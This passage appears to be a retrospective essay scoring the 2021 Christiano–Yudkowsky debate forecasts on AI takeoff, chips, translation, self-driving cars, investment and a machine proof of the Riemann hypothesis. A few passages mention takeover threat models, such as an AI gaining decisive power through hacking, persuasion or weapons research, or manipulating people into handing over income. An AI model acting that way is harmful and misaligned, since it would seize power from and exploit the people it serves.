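In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation. Because less than four years remained, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real rate of about 19% a year or more. At a normal real rate of 2%, he would need to put the chance of the world ending at about 46% to break even, so the terms reveal more about his beliefs than Yudkowsky's terms did about his. But Colbourn may have had a motive other than money. He had made a similar €10,000 bet in 2024, with the money going to a group that campaigns to pause AI, and said he did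 so largely to show how seriously he took the danger. He had trouble arranging other large bets because he could not easily guarantee repayment.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could have adapted this design to growth, with Christiano paying Yudkowsky up front and Yudkowsky repaying a larger sum if the 10% year arrived. Each could expect to profit by his own odds. But they mainly wanted credit as forecasters, which nobody can award before the event. When Yudkowsky asked in September whether any of his own forecasts could come true before the end, Christiano joked that by the end he would "already have all the epistemic credit" he needed.

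### The three events Yudkowsky named

Yudkowsky wrote under the 2022 post that they had arrived at the Olympiad bet only after he named several events that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own. He listed three:

1. Programmers of ordinary ability earn $10 million a year. (He gave the level as that of an acquaintance, Mike Blume.)
2. The world economy doubles within some four-year period before the world ends.
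3. Someone spends $10 trillion training a single AI model.

Of the three events, Christiano accepted only the economic doubling as his own forecast. He did not expect there ever to be many programmers earning $10 million, and he thought people would have to face the danger from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. A bet on those two events would therefore have tested Yudkowsky's understanding of Christiano's view.

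None of them has happened. METR's first trial paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in 2025, or about $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. That pay would have to rise more than thirtyfold to reach $10 million.

World growth has stayed close to its usual rate. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gives 3.3% for 2024. 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, reports the Fund's October 2026 figure of 3.5% for 2025 and its forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Output would grow by 14% over those four years, compared with 46% for the event Christiano offered and 100% for a doubling.

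The IMF thinks heavy AI investment is already supporting demand, but that it is not yet clear whether AI will raise productivity enough to increase what the world can supply. A burst of data-centre building could raise measured growth before AI had automated much, and Christiano's terms for a bet did not specify whether such growth would count.

These figures fit Yudkowsky's forecast so far, but they are weak evidence against Christiano, who set no date in September 2021 and then allowed until 2045. The next few years could provide better evidence of which forecast is right. If AI reaches the abilities some forecasters now expect in 2027 or 2028, there will hardly be time for four years of fast growth first.

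### Training runs and investment

Nobody is close to spending $10 trillion on one model. That is nearly 600 times Anthropic's total operating costs for the first half of 2026 and more than ten times its purchase and lease commitments, which cover many years and many models.

Christiano suggested training runs costing $1 billion as a softer version. He assumed he considered these much more likely than Yudkowsky did, though he did not think they would falsify Yudkowsky's worldview. This forecast has held up well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a 2024 interview that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. But Yudkowsky had given no odds, so there is no way to calculate how much credit Christiano earned.

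In September 2021 Christiano had also forecast that research spending would rise to something more like trillions of dollars a year in the years just before AI transforms the world. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research at the time. He thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, one of his firmest statements that night, but he hoped they could find something earlier to bet on. He could imagine AI earning trillions if it escaped regulation as Bitcoin had, perhaps by talking huge numbers of people into giving away their income, but he did not mainly expect this.

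Investment has moved much closer to Christiano's figure. Anthropic's commitments alone average over $100 billion a year through 2030. Some of this will pay for serving customers, so it is not directly comparable with Christiano's estimates of research spending. A few companies spending this much could together invest trillions over several years, but that is still well short of trillions a year.

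Revenue is further behind. The latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI total about $120 billion. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 45%, it would pass $1 trillion a year in mid-2028. Reaching that level would contradict what Yudkowsky said about his model, but growth has been slowing and may not continue at that rate.

A bet on investment would have had the same payment problem. Christiano could have won once spending reached the trillions, but Yudkowsky would have won only if the world ended first, and then he could not have collected.

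### Whether growth is the right thing to measure

Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in 2020 that gross world product (GWP) is a poor measure of takeoff. People trying to reduce the danger from AI care most about when they will lose the ability to change the outcome, and he thought this could happen before growth accelerates. An AI could gain decisive power through hacking, persuasion or weapons research without first spreading through farming, construction and the rest of the economy.

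Yudkowsky's objection was similar but broader. He told Christiano that caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him, and he suspected that this hid an important part of their disagreement. Dropping GDP from the argument would not satisfy him, because he rejected the expectation of smooth effects whatever the measure.

Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" partly answers this by arguing that slightly worse AI comes first, so systems similar to the decisive one would already be changing the economy. This depends on people using the earlier systems in the economy, which Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would prevent.

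Events in 2026 give the objection some support, because anyone watching only world output would have missed the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. This does not show that output will stay ordinary until a catastrophe, since faster research can take time to affect the economy.

Christiano also used money for a practical reason. He said in the chat that being "worth a lot of $" was the only general way he had of identifying developments that people care about. Without that measure, he and Yudkowsky would have had to argue case by case, as they had over AlphaGo, about whether enough people had been working on a problem for a jump to count. But he concluded that if Yudkowsky thought regulation could stop even world-ending AI from earning much beforehand, many of the disagreements that would have been easiest to specify were gone.

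## Forecasts on Nvidia, translation, chatbots and self-driving cars

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed particular companies and products, and Christiano gave numerical forecasts for several of them. Yudkowsky answered with looser guesses or said he had no opposing forecast, so neither could gain credit over the other. Some of the forecasts were still precise enough to check.

### Nvidia's lead in chips

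Nvidia designs GPUs, the chips on which most developers train AI. In their published September chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Nvidia because Yudkowsky had called Google's AI chips, TPUs, a significant jump over GPUs. Christiano thought TPUs were basically the same and probably a bit worse. He added that Nvidia sold GPUs at a "10x markup", which he took to be the size of its lead.

Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could keep such a markup, which struck him as "pretty un-Paul-ish". Bitcoin miners and AI developers were already spending heavily on chips, and in Christiano's view that kind of money draws in competitors. Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead hadn't been worth much, because the company had historically sold few GPUs, especially outside gaming. He guessed that the lead would not last, and pointed to how quickly Google had caught up.

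He expected the markup to shrink over the coming years and buyers to eventually move away from GPUs. This would make computing cheaper, though more expensive silicon would offset part of the saving. He said Nvidia's shares might do fine in a general AI boom but would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI.

Yudkowsky had no counter-forecast. He said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but less impressed if he was right only about the markup. (Investors may also expect the markup to shrink, in which case the share price already reflects it.) He asked Christiano to name the other companies, and Christiano offered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many of its rivals.

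Comparing Nvidia's shares with TSMC's made some sense because TSMC earns money from AI chips whoever designs them, so the comparison partly isolates the value of Nvidia's designs. But Yudkowsky pointed out that comparing two shares is noisy and that China might invade Taiwan. Christiano agreed about Taiwan and added that TSMC was not very exposed to AI.

Christiano had already lost this bet once. He had moved most of his Nvidia holding into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% over the following year while Nvidia rose 70%. The money he moved was therefore worth about 12% less than if he had left it in Nvidia. He said the loss only made him like the bet more for the next year.

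The outcome depends on the timespan, which Christiano and Yudkowsky never fixed. Technology shares fell sharply in the year after the chat. Nvidia lost about 41% and TSMC's New York shares about a third, so Christiano would have been roughly a tenth ahead.

Yudkowsky had first asked about "the next couple of years", and over two years the forecast was badly wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by September 2023 Nvidia's shares had doubled from their price at the time of the chat, while TSMC's had fallen by about a quarter. By the end of 2025, an investor who had swapped $100 of Nvidia for TSMC on the night of the chat would have had about $250 instead of about $840, leaving out dividends.

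Nvidia's profits kept growing in 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, roughly double the figure a year earlier. Earnings were $2.70 a share, almost thirty times the split-adjusted figure of about $0.09 for the last quarter Nvidia reported before the chat.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, gives an estimate of the markup. If the margin is *g*, the average ratio of price to cost is 1 / (1 − *g*), so a tenfold markup needs a margin of 90%. Nvidia's margin was about 65% just before the chat, a ratio of 2.8. Xinhua reported 74.8% for the latest quarter, a ratio of 4.0. By this measure, Nvidia's markup rose by about 40% over five years.

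These are averages for the whole company, and its mix of products has changed. Gaming was its largest source of revenue in the summer of 2021, and data centres now bring in 93%. If data-centre chips always carried a higher markup, the average could have risen even if the markup on each kind of chip had fallen. Christiano's figure of ten may also have compared the price of a chip with the cost of its silicon alone. But a falling markup is hard to reconcile with such a large rise in the average. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives a forecast margin of 71–72% for the following quarter, which would still put the ratio at about 3.5.

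Christiano's explanation has held up less well than the number. He thought Nvidia kept its lead because it wasn't worth challenging. But Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, about 18 times the figure in mid-2021, so the lead has been worth challenging for years. Competitors did challenge it, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Yet Google's cloud business is also one of the customers receiving Nvidia's newest system, according to secwatch.observer. Perhaps demand has grown so fast that several chip designers can sell everything they make without cutting prices. If so, the markup may still shrink when demand slows.

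### Machine translation in 2024

In early November, during their argument over EfficientZero, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a less obscure example. Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if one company released really good machine translation in 2022 and sold a lot of it before others stole its ideas or Google bought the company. Christiano said he would first have to learn how much Google worked on translation and what it earned. He thought ten competent people could quite plausibly beat Google Translate by a significant margin, but he did not expect a newcomer to do so for widely spoken languages at Google's very low cost.

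Christiano then invited a question about 2024 and promised to answer with his median, an outcome that reality was as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Yudkowsky asked whether he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a translator. Christiano's median was real-time translation about as good as a "+1 stdev bilingual speaker" (one standard deviation above the mean, or better than about 84% of people) who listens and types the result as fast as possible. He thought translation into speech would probably exist too, with more delay and at a higher cost, but that video-call software would not include it because the experience would be too awkward.

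Christiano guessed that Google would have a fairly large lead and that most translation would still be free. He also guessed that translation of that quality would cost about $0.01 a word and that the whole area would earn tens of millions of dollars a year. He said all these answers were easy to beat because he hadn't thought about them much.

Yudkowsky agreed about the small profits, since he expected either fierce competition or a free service from Google. He disagreed more about research. He imagined perhaps 300 programmers working on translation worldwide, most of them applying known methods to another language or making a small change to beat a record by 1.2%. GPT-3 seemed to him to understand text well enough that really good translation had to be possible with existing technology. But he thought people could fail to notice this "for arbitrarily long amounts of time".

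Christiano asked why, if so, the same would not happen with AI that transforms the world. He did not see why a neglected idea should have a 50% chance of upending that field but less than a 10% chance of upending translation. When Yudkowsky asked what boring progress would look like, Christiano described training a big language model, giving it extra practice in reading one language and writing another, and then refining it on a smaller set of good translations. He said developers would increasingly use one giant model for everything.

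By 2024 the artist and the client could have communicated through a general chatbot, which could translate ordinary text between major languages well enough for a working conversation. In May that year OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting aloud between English and Italian. Christiano named neither the languages nor the population of speakers, so it is impossible to settle whether this matched a bilingual speaker one standard deviation above the mean. His median still looks about right for widely spoken languages. He was half right about video calls, since Zoom and Google Meet had added translated captions by the end of 2022, but Google Meet didn't begin to offer translated speech until 2025.

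Christiano's guess about Google's lead was wrong. In 2024, human judges at WMT, the yearly machine translation contest, ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at or near the top for most of the language pairs. Claude is a general model of the kind he had described, so he was right about the method.

Christiano's guess at the price was far too high. He noted a few minutes later that GPT-3 already produced about 10,000 words for a dollar, or $0.0001 a word. At OpenAI's prices in the autumn of 2024, translating a thousand words with GPT-4o cost around two cents, roughly 1/500 of his guess.

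The $50 million revenue figure was probably too low. At a cent a word, it implies that customers worldwide paid for only five billion words of translation. Google said in 2016 that its free service handled more than 100 billion words a day, so it would translate that many in about 70 minutes. In May 2024 investors valued a single translation company, DeepL, at $2 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a whole market earning tens of millions.

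Later that month, in the comments under the September log, Christiano guessed that machine translation was already worth about $100 million a year and would roughly double each year, which gives $800 million by 2024. He may have been counting sales in his first estimate and value to users in this one. Nobody can now properly check either series of figures, or apply his threefold-growth measure to it, because general chatbots now do much of the translation and do not charge for it separately.

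Yudkowsky said in the same comments that his model allowed large jumps in how many people used machine translation, and asked whether Christiano expected the number of users, as well as revenue, to rise gradually. Christiano expected the value to rise gradually, but thought counts of users or words depended too much on definitions. Yudkowsky was right that language models like GPT-3 already contained most of what good translation needed. Developers noticed within about three years, which doesn't refute his guess about unnoticed potential, because "arbitrarily long" sets no minimum.

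### Tesla and Waymo

Yudkowsky next asked whether Tesla would crack self-driving and become a $3 trillion company instead of a $1 trillion one, or whether Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, would beat it and make its shares crater. Christiano gave these odds:

- He put the chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024 at one in three.
- If it did, Tesla would probably be worth more than $3 trillion, and there was a two-in-three chance that Waymo would also have spread to a lot of cities.
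- If it didn't, there was a 10% chance that Waymo would operate in about half of the big US cities.

He wasn't sure the numbers made sense, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure his questions did. The numbers are at least consistent. Multiplying them out gives a 22% chance that both companies would succeed, 11% for Tesla alone, 7% for Waymo alone and 60% for neither. (The bar for Waymo is higher when Tesla fails, so the first and third figures do not add up to one forecast about Waymo.)

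Neither met these standards. At the end of 2024, Tesla was selling a product called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which required the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. When it opened a small taxi service in Austin the following June, it put an employee in each car to monitor it. Tesla was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of 2024, but this doesn't test the $3 trillion forecast, which applied only if the cars could drive themselves. Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, far fewer than half of the big cities.

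Christiano had therefore given his highest probability to what happened. If Yudkowsky had given "neither" 90%, he would have outscored Christiano by log₂(0.9 / 0.6), about 0.6 bits, but he offered no number. One in three was probably too high for Tesla, which was still far from removing the driver in 2024, but a single miss at those odds doesn't prove that the forecast was mistaken.

### Whether the world would end before cars drove themselves

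In September, Yudkowsky had said that a company about to end the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, which regulators would normally approve a few years after everyone was dead. Christiano thought self-driving cars would very likely already be widespread by then. He said the remaining question was whether the newest improvements could be added to them.

A commenter under the published log quoted a later, blunter version, in which Yudkowsky very tentatively guessed "AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". The commenter took this to mean Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere a human can, and proposed a bet that at least a month would pass between the first such car and the end of the world. To avoid disputes, the commenter required that the public be able to buy or hire the car and that it drive itself from an East Coast city to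 a West Coast one.

Yudkowsky did not accept. He replied that once people could buy a self-driving car, the event Christiano confidently predicted, and that he himself had no firm view on, would already have happened. He could then infer very little from his model about how much time was left. He would learn only how hard the AI and regulatory problems had been.

If "commercialized" includes driverless taxis, his guess was already wrong when he made it, because Waymo had been charging for driverless rides in the Phoenix suburbs since October 2020. If it means a car that anyone can buy and send anywhere, Waymo's taxis do not count, because they operate only in particular service areas. His guess was tentative, and he gave no probability.

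He was also partly right about regulators. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. But the state let Waymo expand, and Tesla's main obstacle in 2024 was that its cars still needed a driver. Regulation delayed some companies without stopping the technology, and Yudkowsky's story about regulatory approval requires a stronger effect than that.

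### Romantic chatbots

Yudkowsky thought chatbots that act as romantic partners would make money sooner, since hardly anyone regulated them. He called them "waifutech", after anime fans' word for a character they treat as a wife. In the comments, he gave his "sheer impression" that they would earn $1 billion a year before AI had "freedom-of-the-road". He would not have been surprised if they already earned that much in China.

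He saw a problem with his own comparison, since some restricted use of self-driving technology might earn a lot without any real advance. He wrote that the existing technology would be worth $10 billion a year if people built new cities around its limits. Christiano didn't know what "freedom of the road" meant and asked whether it was more ambitious than self-driving taxis or trucks. He suggested waiting to see when a service like Waymo's, or the self-driving trucking business, reached an agreed level of revenue.

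With that change, the forecast is about which of two kinds of product reaches $1 billion first. Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025. At an assumed $20 to $25 each, they would have brought in around $300 million. In August 2025, the analytics firm Appfigures estimated that companion apps would bring in about $120 million through the app stores that year. So self-driving cars seem to have been ahead, with neither product close to $1 billion.

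The second figure leaves out a lot, though, including subscriptions sold on websites or on most Android phones in China. It also leaves out people who use general chatbots as partners without paying for a dedicated app. The forecast is too vague to judge, because Yudkowsky could still win the race under one definition and have lost it in 2020 under another.

In the September chat he had also described what people might see by 2031 if AGI had not arrived, including companions running on "GPT-6" that were a loud source of moral panic and a $100 billion industry. From $120 million in 2025, revenue would have to triple every year for six years to reach that size. He offered this as a possibility, so a much smaller industry in 2031 would not count as a failed forecast.

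### The outcomes together

| Forecast | Made by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's shares fall relative to TSMC's | Christiano | About a tenth behind after one year, far ahead after two | Right for one year, then wrong |
| Nvidia's markup erodes | Christiano | Price-to-cost ratio rose from about 2.8 to 4.0 | Wrong so far |
| Text translation as good as a strong bilingual speaker in 2024 | Christiano | Good for widely spoken languages | Roughly right, but no agreed test |
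| Google well ahead in translation in 2024 | Christiano | General models from other companies matched or beat it | Wrong |
| Translation costs about $0.01 a word in 2024 | Christiano | About 500 times cheaper | Wrong |
| Translation earns tens of millions of dollars in 2024 | Christiano | One company alone was valued at $2 billion | Probably too low |
| People may long overlook how good translation could be | Yudkowsky | Developers noticed within about three years | Too vague |
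| Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 (one in three) | Christiano | Drivers still had to supervise | Did not happen |
| Tesla is worth over $3 trillion if it succeeds | Christiano | It did not succeed | Never tested |
| Waymo in many cities if Tesla succeeds (two in three) | Christiano | Tesla did not succeed | Never tested |
| Waymo in half of big US cities if Tesla fails (10%) | Christiano | Three metropolitan areas | Did not happen |
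| AI kills everyone before self-driving cars are commercialised | Yudkowsky | Driverless taxis were already on sale | Wrong if taxis count, otherwise too vague |
| Romantic chatbots earn $1 billion before cars drive freely | Yudkowsky | Depends on what counts as driving freely | Too vague |

Christiano made all the clear errors, but this is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because he answered nearly every question with a number or a specific description of what he expected, while Yudkowsky mostly gave impressions that few outcomes could prove wrong.

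### Bearing on takeoff

The Nvidia forecast matters most to the larger argument because Christiano derived it from his general view. He had told Yudkowsky that when an industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars, it is hard for anyone to pull ahead. Yudkowsky replied the next day that TSMC, and Intel before it, had an advantage no one else shared, even though competitors were investing billions. Nvidia has since kept an unusually profitable lead through its industry's largest investment boom. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view that heavy investment by competitors does not reliably stop one company from staying ahead.

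Nvidia's continued lead is weaker evidence for a sudden takeoff, because the company was already ahead in 2021 and stayed ahead without a sudden jump. Christiano could also answer that Nvidia sells its chips to every large AI developer, so no single developer gets the advantage. In November he argued that a group with better software would still need enormous amounts of hardware to compete, because he thought a year of software progress was worth only about a doubling of hardware. A chip company's large lead is consistent with that argument if the company sells to everyone, but would weaken it if the company sold to only one developer.

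Translation came closer to the test Christiano had proposed. He told Yudkowsky that if transformative AI would be like translation, with Google publishing many papers and then losing to a new idea, Yudkowsky should expect the same thing to happen to Google Translate. Google did lose its lead, but to large language models, which by then had more money and people behind them than any other part of AI. That made this an ordinary result by Christiano's rules, though a translation specialist could fairly have called it an upset from outside the field.

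The car forecasts do little to distinguish the two views. Waymo took four years to expand from the Phoenix suburbs to three metropolitan areas. That pace fits Christiano's expectation that AI becomes useful by small steps, but it fits Yudkowsky's view equally well, since he expected AI to spread slowly through the ordinary economy until it no longer needed anyone's permission.

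## Why so few bets were found

By the end of November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed more than a dozen candidate bets but had recorded clearly opposed odds on only one, about the Olympiad. Ajeya Cotra, who joined their talks that September, tried repeatedly to find others. The logs of those talks contain two more candidates that came close, and the event predicted in one of them has since happened.

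### Both men followed the trends

Yudkowsky offered an explanation in the comments under the first log. He summarised his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth all the way through. Both men knew the research on good forecasting, so both would predict the next few years by extending straight-line trends wherever they could find them. They would therefore make similar forecasts of most measurable things until late in the process.

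To get round this, Cotra proposed betting on how many of a set of benchmarks would rise faster than their trend with model size within two or three years. She offered to find someone to choose the benchmarks. Yudkowsky accepted the broad idea but doubted that they could agree on the odds or on what counted as a break in a trend. He also expected benchmark trends to continue, partly because researchers work to raise the scores whether or not the underlying ability improves.

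Yudkowsky then described how he expected the negotiation to go. He would point to a trend, such as AI taking less and less time to go from human level to well above it, and Christiano would adopt the trend as his own forecast. Yudkowsky would protest that it was *his* trend, and that Christiano's theory ought to predict a constant time. Christiano would answer that he was allowed to follow the data like anyone else, and they would not bet.

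Bets were harder to find because each man thought his view followed from the present-day world, so each deferred to the data over what his theory alone would have predicted. Yudkowsky suggested forecasting the past instead. Someone would tell them a quantity's values for 2010 and 2011, and they would predict its later course without seeing the graph. This would have produced results at once but required subjects that neither of them already knew, and nobody set it up.

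He also asked Christiano which past events he expected not to happen again. Christiano thought they should reconcile their views of past technologies before betting on future ones.

They also cared about different quantities. Yudkowsky said he had not tried to become an expert on how much money went into Intel, because it interested him much less than it interested Christiano. Cotra used the Wright brothers to explain the difference. Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was trying to make machines fly higher, so the first flight did not contradict his view. To Yudkowsky, the first flight just happened, and people later fitted it into a story about transport. Christiano's view therefore implied no strong forecast about many of the events Yudkowsky found most telling.

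Cotra thought she had found one disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about language models. She understood Yudkowsky to doubt that people would find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3, and suggested betting on how much sense people thought the models made. He replied that human judgement is harder to game than a benchmark but also much harder to measure and bet on. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was plainly more coherent, so Christiano would have won the bet if Cotra had understood Yudkowsky correctly.

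### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky had been looking for an event that would fit his view better than Christiano's and that people could observe before the end of the world. He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. A proof would be a spectacular feat with almost no economic value, so Christiano's account of rising investment and output gave no particular reason to expect one.

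Christiano answered that there was a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained 7% annual growth in world output, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 90%.

Yudkowsky said he was confident mostly because he did not expect such growth at all. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if AI took a relatively long time to arrive and 40% if the end came within five years, because people might be too rushed to get round to it. He also worried that growth could reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. Before betting at even 80%, he wanted Carl Shulman or a superforecaster to estimate when that might happen. He asked whether Christiano would accept the vaguer statement that a proof before fast growth "sounds more" like Yudkowsky's world.

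Christiano didn't think a proof would be very surprising. He thought 7% growth would come so close to the end that there would be plenty of time for a proof first, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of one in three. He and Yudkowsky moved on without agreeing on odds.

The proof came first, while world output was growing at about 3% a year. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. They wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, and by the next day independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers.

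If Yudkowsky had settled on 80%, he would have gained log₂(0.80 / 0.33), or about 1.3 bits, more than he gained from the Olympiad. Christiano could also have won, if fast growth had come first. That makes this the best bet they failed to make. They would still have needed to define "automated", because a professional mathematician worked with Claude on the proof.

Without a bet, people can decide afterwards what the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky calling it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky was more guarded. He said the problem might be unusually open to methods still separated from AGI by "great algorithmic gaps", and he suspected that it might have little connection with the AI that ends the world.

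Yudkowsky did commit himself more firmly before the proof appeared, by naming it as a dangerous threshold, as Snider (2026) notes in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. Snider agrees that the proof points to short timelines but thinks it should not make anyone more pessimistic. In Snider's view, it is lucky for safety that AI has become superhuman at research before it can act independently across the real world.

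### How much one idea can improve AI

The other bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly made was about large gains from single ideas. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky thought he was extremely likely to win a bet on that, and asked whether transformers would have counted when they appeared in 2017.

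Christiano first thought they probably wouldn't. He then looked at the original paper and found a gain of roughly 100 times on English–German translation and 10 times on English–French. He admitted this surprised him and was evidence against his view. Yudkowsky advised him to have someone check the figures, because a surprising claim in a paper is more likely than most to be wrong.

Christiano kept to his forecast, but said the largest likely gain depended on how many people were working on the problem. He guessed that it was already below tenfold in machine translation and would be below twofold for tasks that could transform the world. If DeepMind matched the best existing translation the next year with a tenth of the computing power, that would be "a significant strike" against him. Yudkowsky was encouraged, because they had finally found an event that was unlikely on Christiano's view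 but possible on his own.

They then tried to imagine how such a case would look in 2023 and ran into trouble with the measurement:

- Companies rarely publish what it would cost to reach the same result by the older method, and nobody would spend ten times the price of a large model just to settle a bet.
- Yudkowsky expected older methods to stop improving at some point, however much computing power they got. There would then be no multiple to report.
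- Christiano expected a new method to show itself through results that the old one could not reach at all, more often than through old results at a tenth of the cost.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would probably have caused this dispute. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024, and it did far better at mathematics than the company's earlier models. But it also used much more computing power for each answer, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could have argued for a long time about how much of the gain came from the idea rather than the extra computing power.

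### Who had to name the question

Christiano had offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose and thought it was now up to Yudkowsky to choose one. He was fine with finding that they agreed about the near future, but he thought that Yudkowsky could not then point to the world in five years and say that it looked as he had expected. He applied the same rule to past events, so AlphaGo and GPT-3 could not vindicate a view that had produced no distinct forecast of them.

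Christiano also thought their positions were unequal. His beliefs about AGI rested on the same picture of technology as his beliefs about the next year, so his near-term forecasts also tested his views on AGI. If Yudkowsky's beliefs about AGI had no connection with nearer events, that was an important difference between them. One reader accepted this description but still thought Yudkowsky was right, which is consistent because a theory can be true yet imply almost nothing about the next five years.

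Yudkowsky thought the duty lay with whoever believes the future is predictable. Christiano's view allowed a narrower range of futures than his own did, so Christiano could simply publish his forecasts. Yudkowsky compared this to economics, where he could publish claims that seemed obvious to him and contradicted popular opinion. (He admitted that he had tried to write such a book and had only isolated chapters to show for it.)

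Christiano answered that a list of his own forecasts would not tell him whether to give Yudkowsky's more attention. Suppose he lists 20 surprising events, gives each a 5% chance, and two of them happen. If Yudkowsky would have given each 20%, the result favours Christiano by about 1.4 to 1. If Yudkowsky would have given each 10%, it favours Yudkowsky by about 1.5 to 1. Comparing the two forecasters therefore requires Yudkowsky's probabilities as well.

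If only one side publishes a list of predictions, the list can show whether its author is well calibrated, but not which side predicts better. Yudkowsky was right that Christiano could have published such a list anyway.

The AI researcher Alex Turner later cited the debate as an example of how rarely people bet about the danger from AI. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the path to an outcome is harder to predict than the outcome itself, just as someone could use physics to predict that people will reach the Moon but not how good rockets will be in five years. Yudkowsky had been willing to bet against any sufficiently ambitious set of Christiano's predictions. Turner objected that this required Christiano to commit himself while Yudkowsky judged him by an unstated standard.

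Yudkowsky could have answered Turner's objection by estimating how many of Christiano's forecasts would fail. If Christiano had made 20 forecasts at 90% each, he would have expected two to fail. Yudkowsky could have said he expected five, without having an opinion on which five.

Yudkowsky suggested using other people's forecasts as a neutral standard. He was most interested in where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, and would have given Christiano credit for beating them even on questions where Yudkowsky had no opposing view. He half-seriously considered investing a $6,000 retirement account as Christiano or Shulman recommended, so that he would notice if their way of thinking worked. Christiano was willing to bet against superforecasters on AI, and Shulman pointed out that Metaculus had suitable forecasts. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both have scored themselves against those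 forecasts without either having to choose the other's questions, but they did not pursue the idea.

They did make some progress by taking turns. Yudkowsky said that as spending on a single model passed $50 billion, the world would start to feel a little more like Christiano's, and that this concession put Christiano slightly in his debt. Christiano then named three signs that would favour Yudkowsky:

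- AI becomes able to run a factory that builds automated factories, but people hardly use it, or use it with little economic effect.
- AI becomes able to replace programmers completely while total investment in improving it is still small.
- DeepMind demonstrates something worth perhaps ten times what it spent on research.

The second can hardly happen now, because the investment has already arrived. The first two also depend on very capable AI, so they could not have given Yudkowsky an early win.

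Christiano may have lost some support by searching for bets. A small, self-selected sample of 35 readers of the September log rated their views on a scale from 1 (agreement with Christiano) to 9 (agreement with Yudkowsky). The average rose from 5.2 before reading to 6.1 afterwards. One reader thought the shift was natural because Christiano had spent the conversation looking for a bet and had made almost no arguments. Another felt that Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable.

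### Claimed track records

In the same comments, Yudkowsky claimed that events had favored his side of the 2008 debate over Hanson's, and he counted himself among a few people who had been right about AI early. In May 2022 a forum user called Jotto999 disputed that this was a meaningful forecasting record, arguing that the events were too vague to resolve and that nobody had fixed beforehand how much each would count. "Log score or it didn't happen," Jotto999 wrote, meaning a score calculated from the probability a forecaster gave to what occurred.

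Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, accused Jotto999 of a double standard for rejecting Yudkowsky's informal successes while promoting an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that listed Yudkowsky's informal failures. Bensinger thought both kinds of evidence were legitimate. People judge the chemist Linus Pauling partly by his discoveries and partly by his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, though he gave probabilities for neither.

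Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's essay was not a forecasting record either, but thought it reasonable to point out apparent mistakes by someone who claims to have anticipated events well. Bensinger called this a much more defensible position. Matthew Barnett added that Yudkowsky was a natural target because he was prominent and had said his record was better than other people's.

Jotto999's standard is too strict as a general rule, since it would leave almost nobody with a record. It is fairer for comparisons such as Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than particular people. Informal successes are weak evidence for that claim because he could choose which ones to count.

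Bensinger thought that even if every influential person in the field made a hundred benchmark forecasts, the results would supply only 1–10% of the evidence about whose judgement to trust on AGI. But he and Yudkowsky believed that AI progress was hard to predict in detail, so they would change their minds substantially if somebody predicted it very well for years. He did not expect to learn much from the two of them trying to do so, because they were fairly sure they didn't know how.

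One side thinks the near future of AI is fairly predictable and the other thinks it isn't. People can test this disagreement because each belief implies a different spread of odds.

### Scoring a wide forecast against a narrow one

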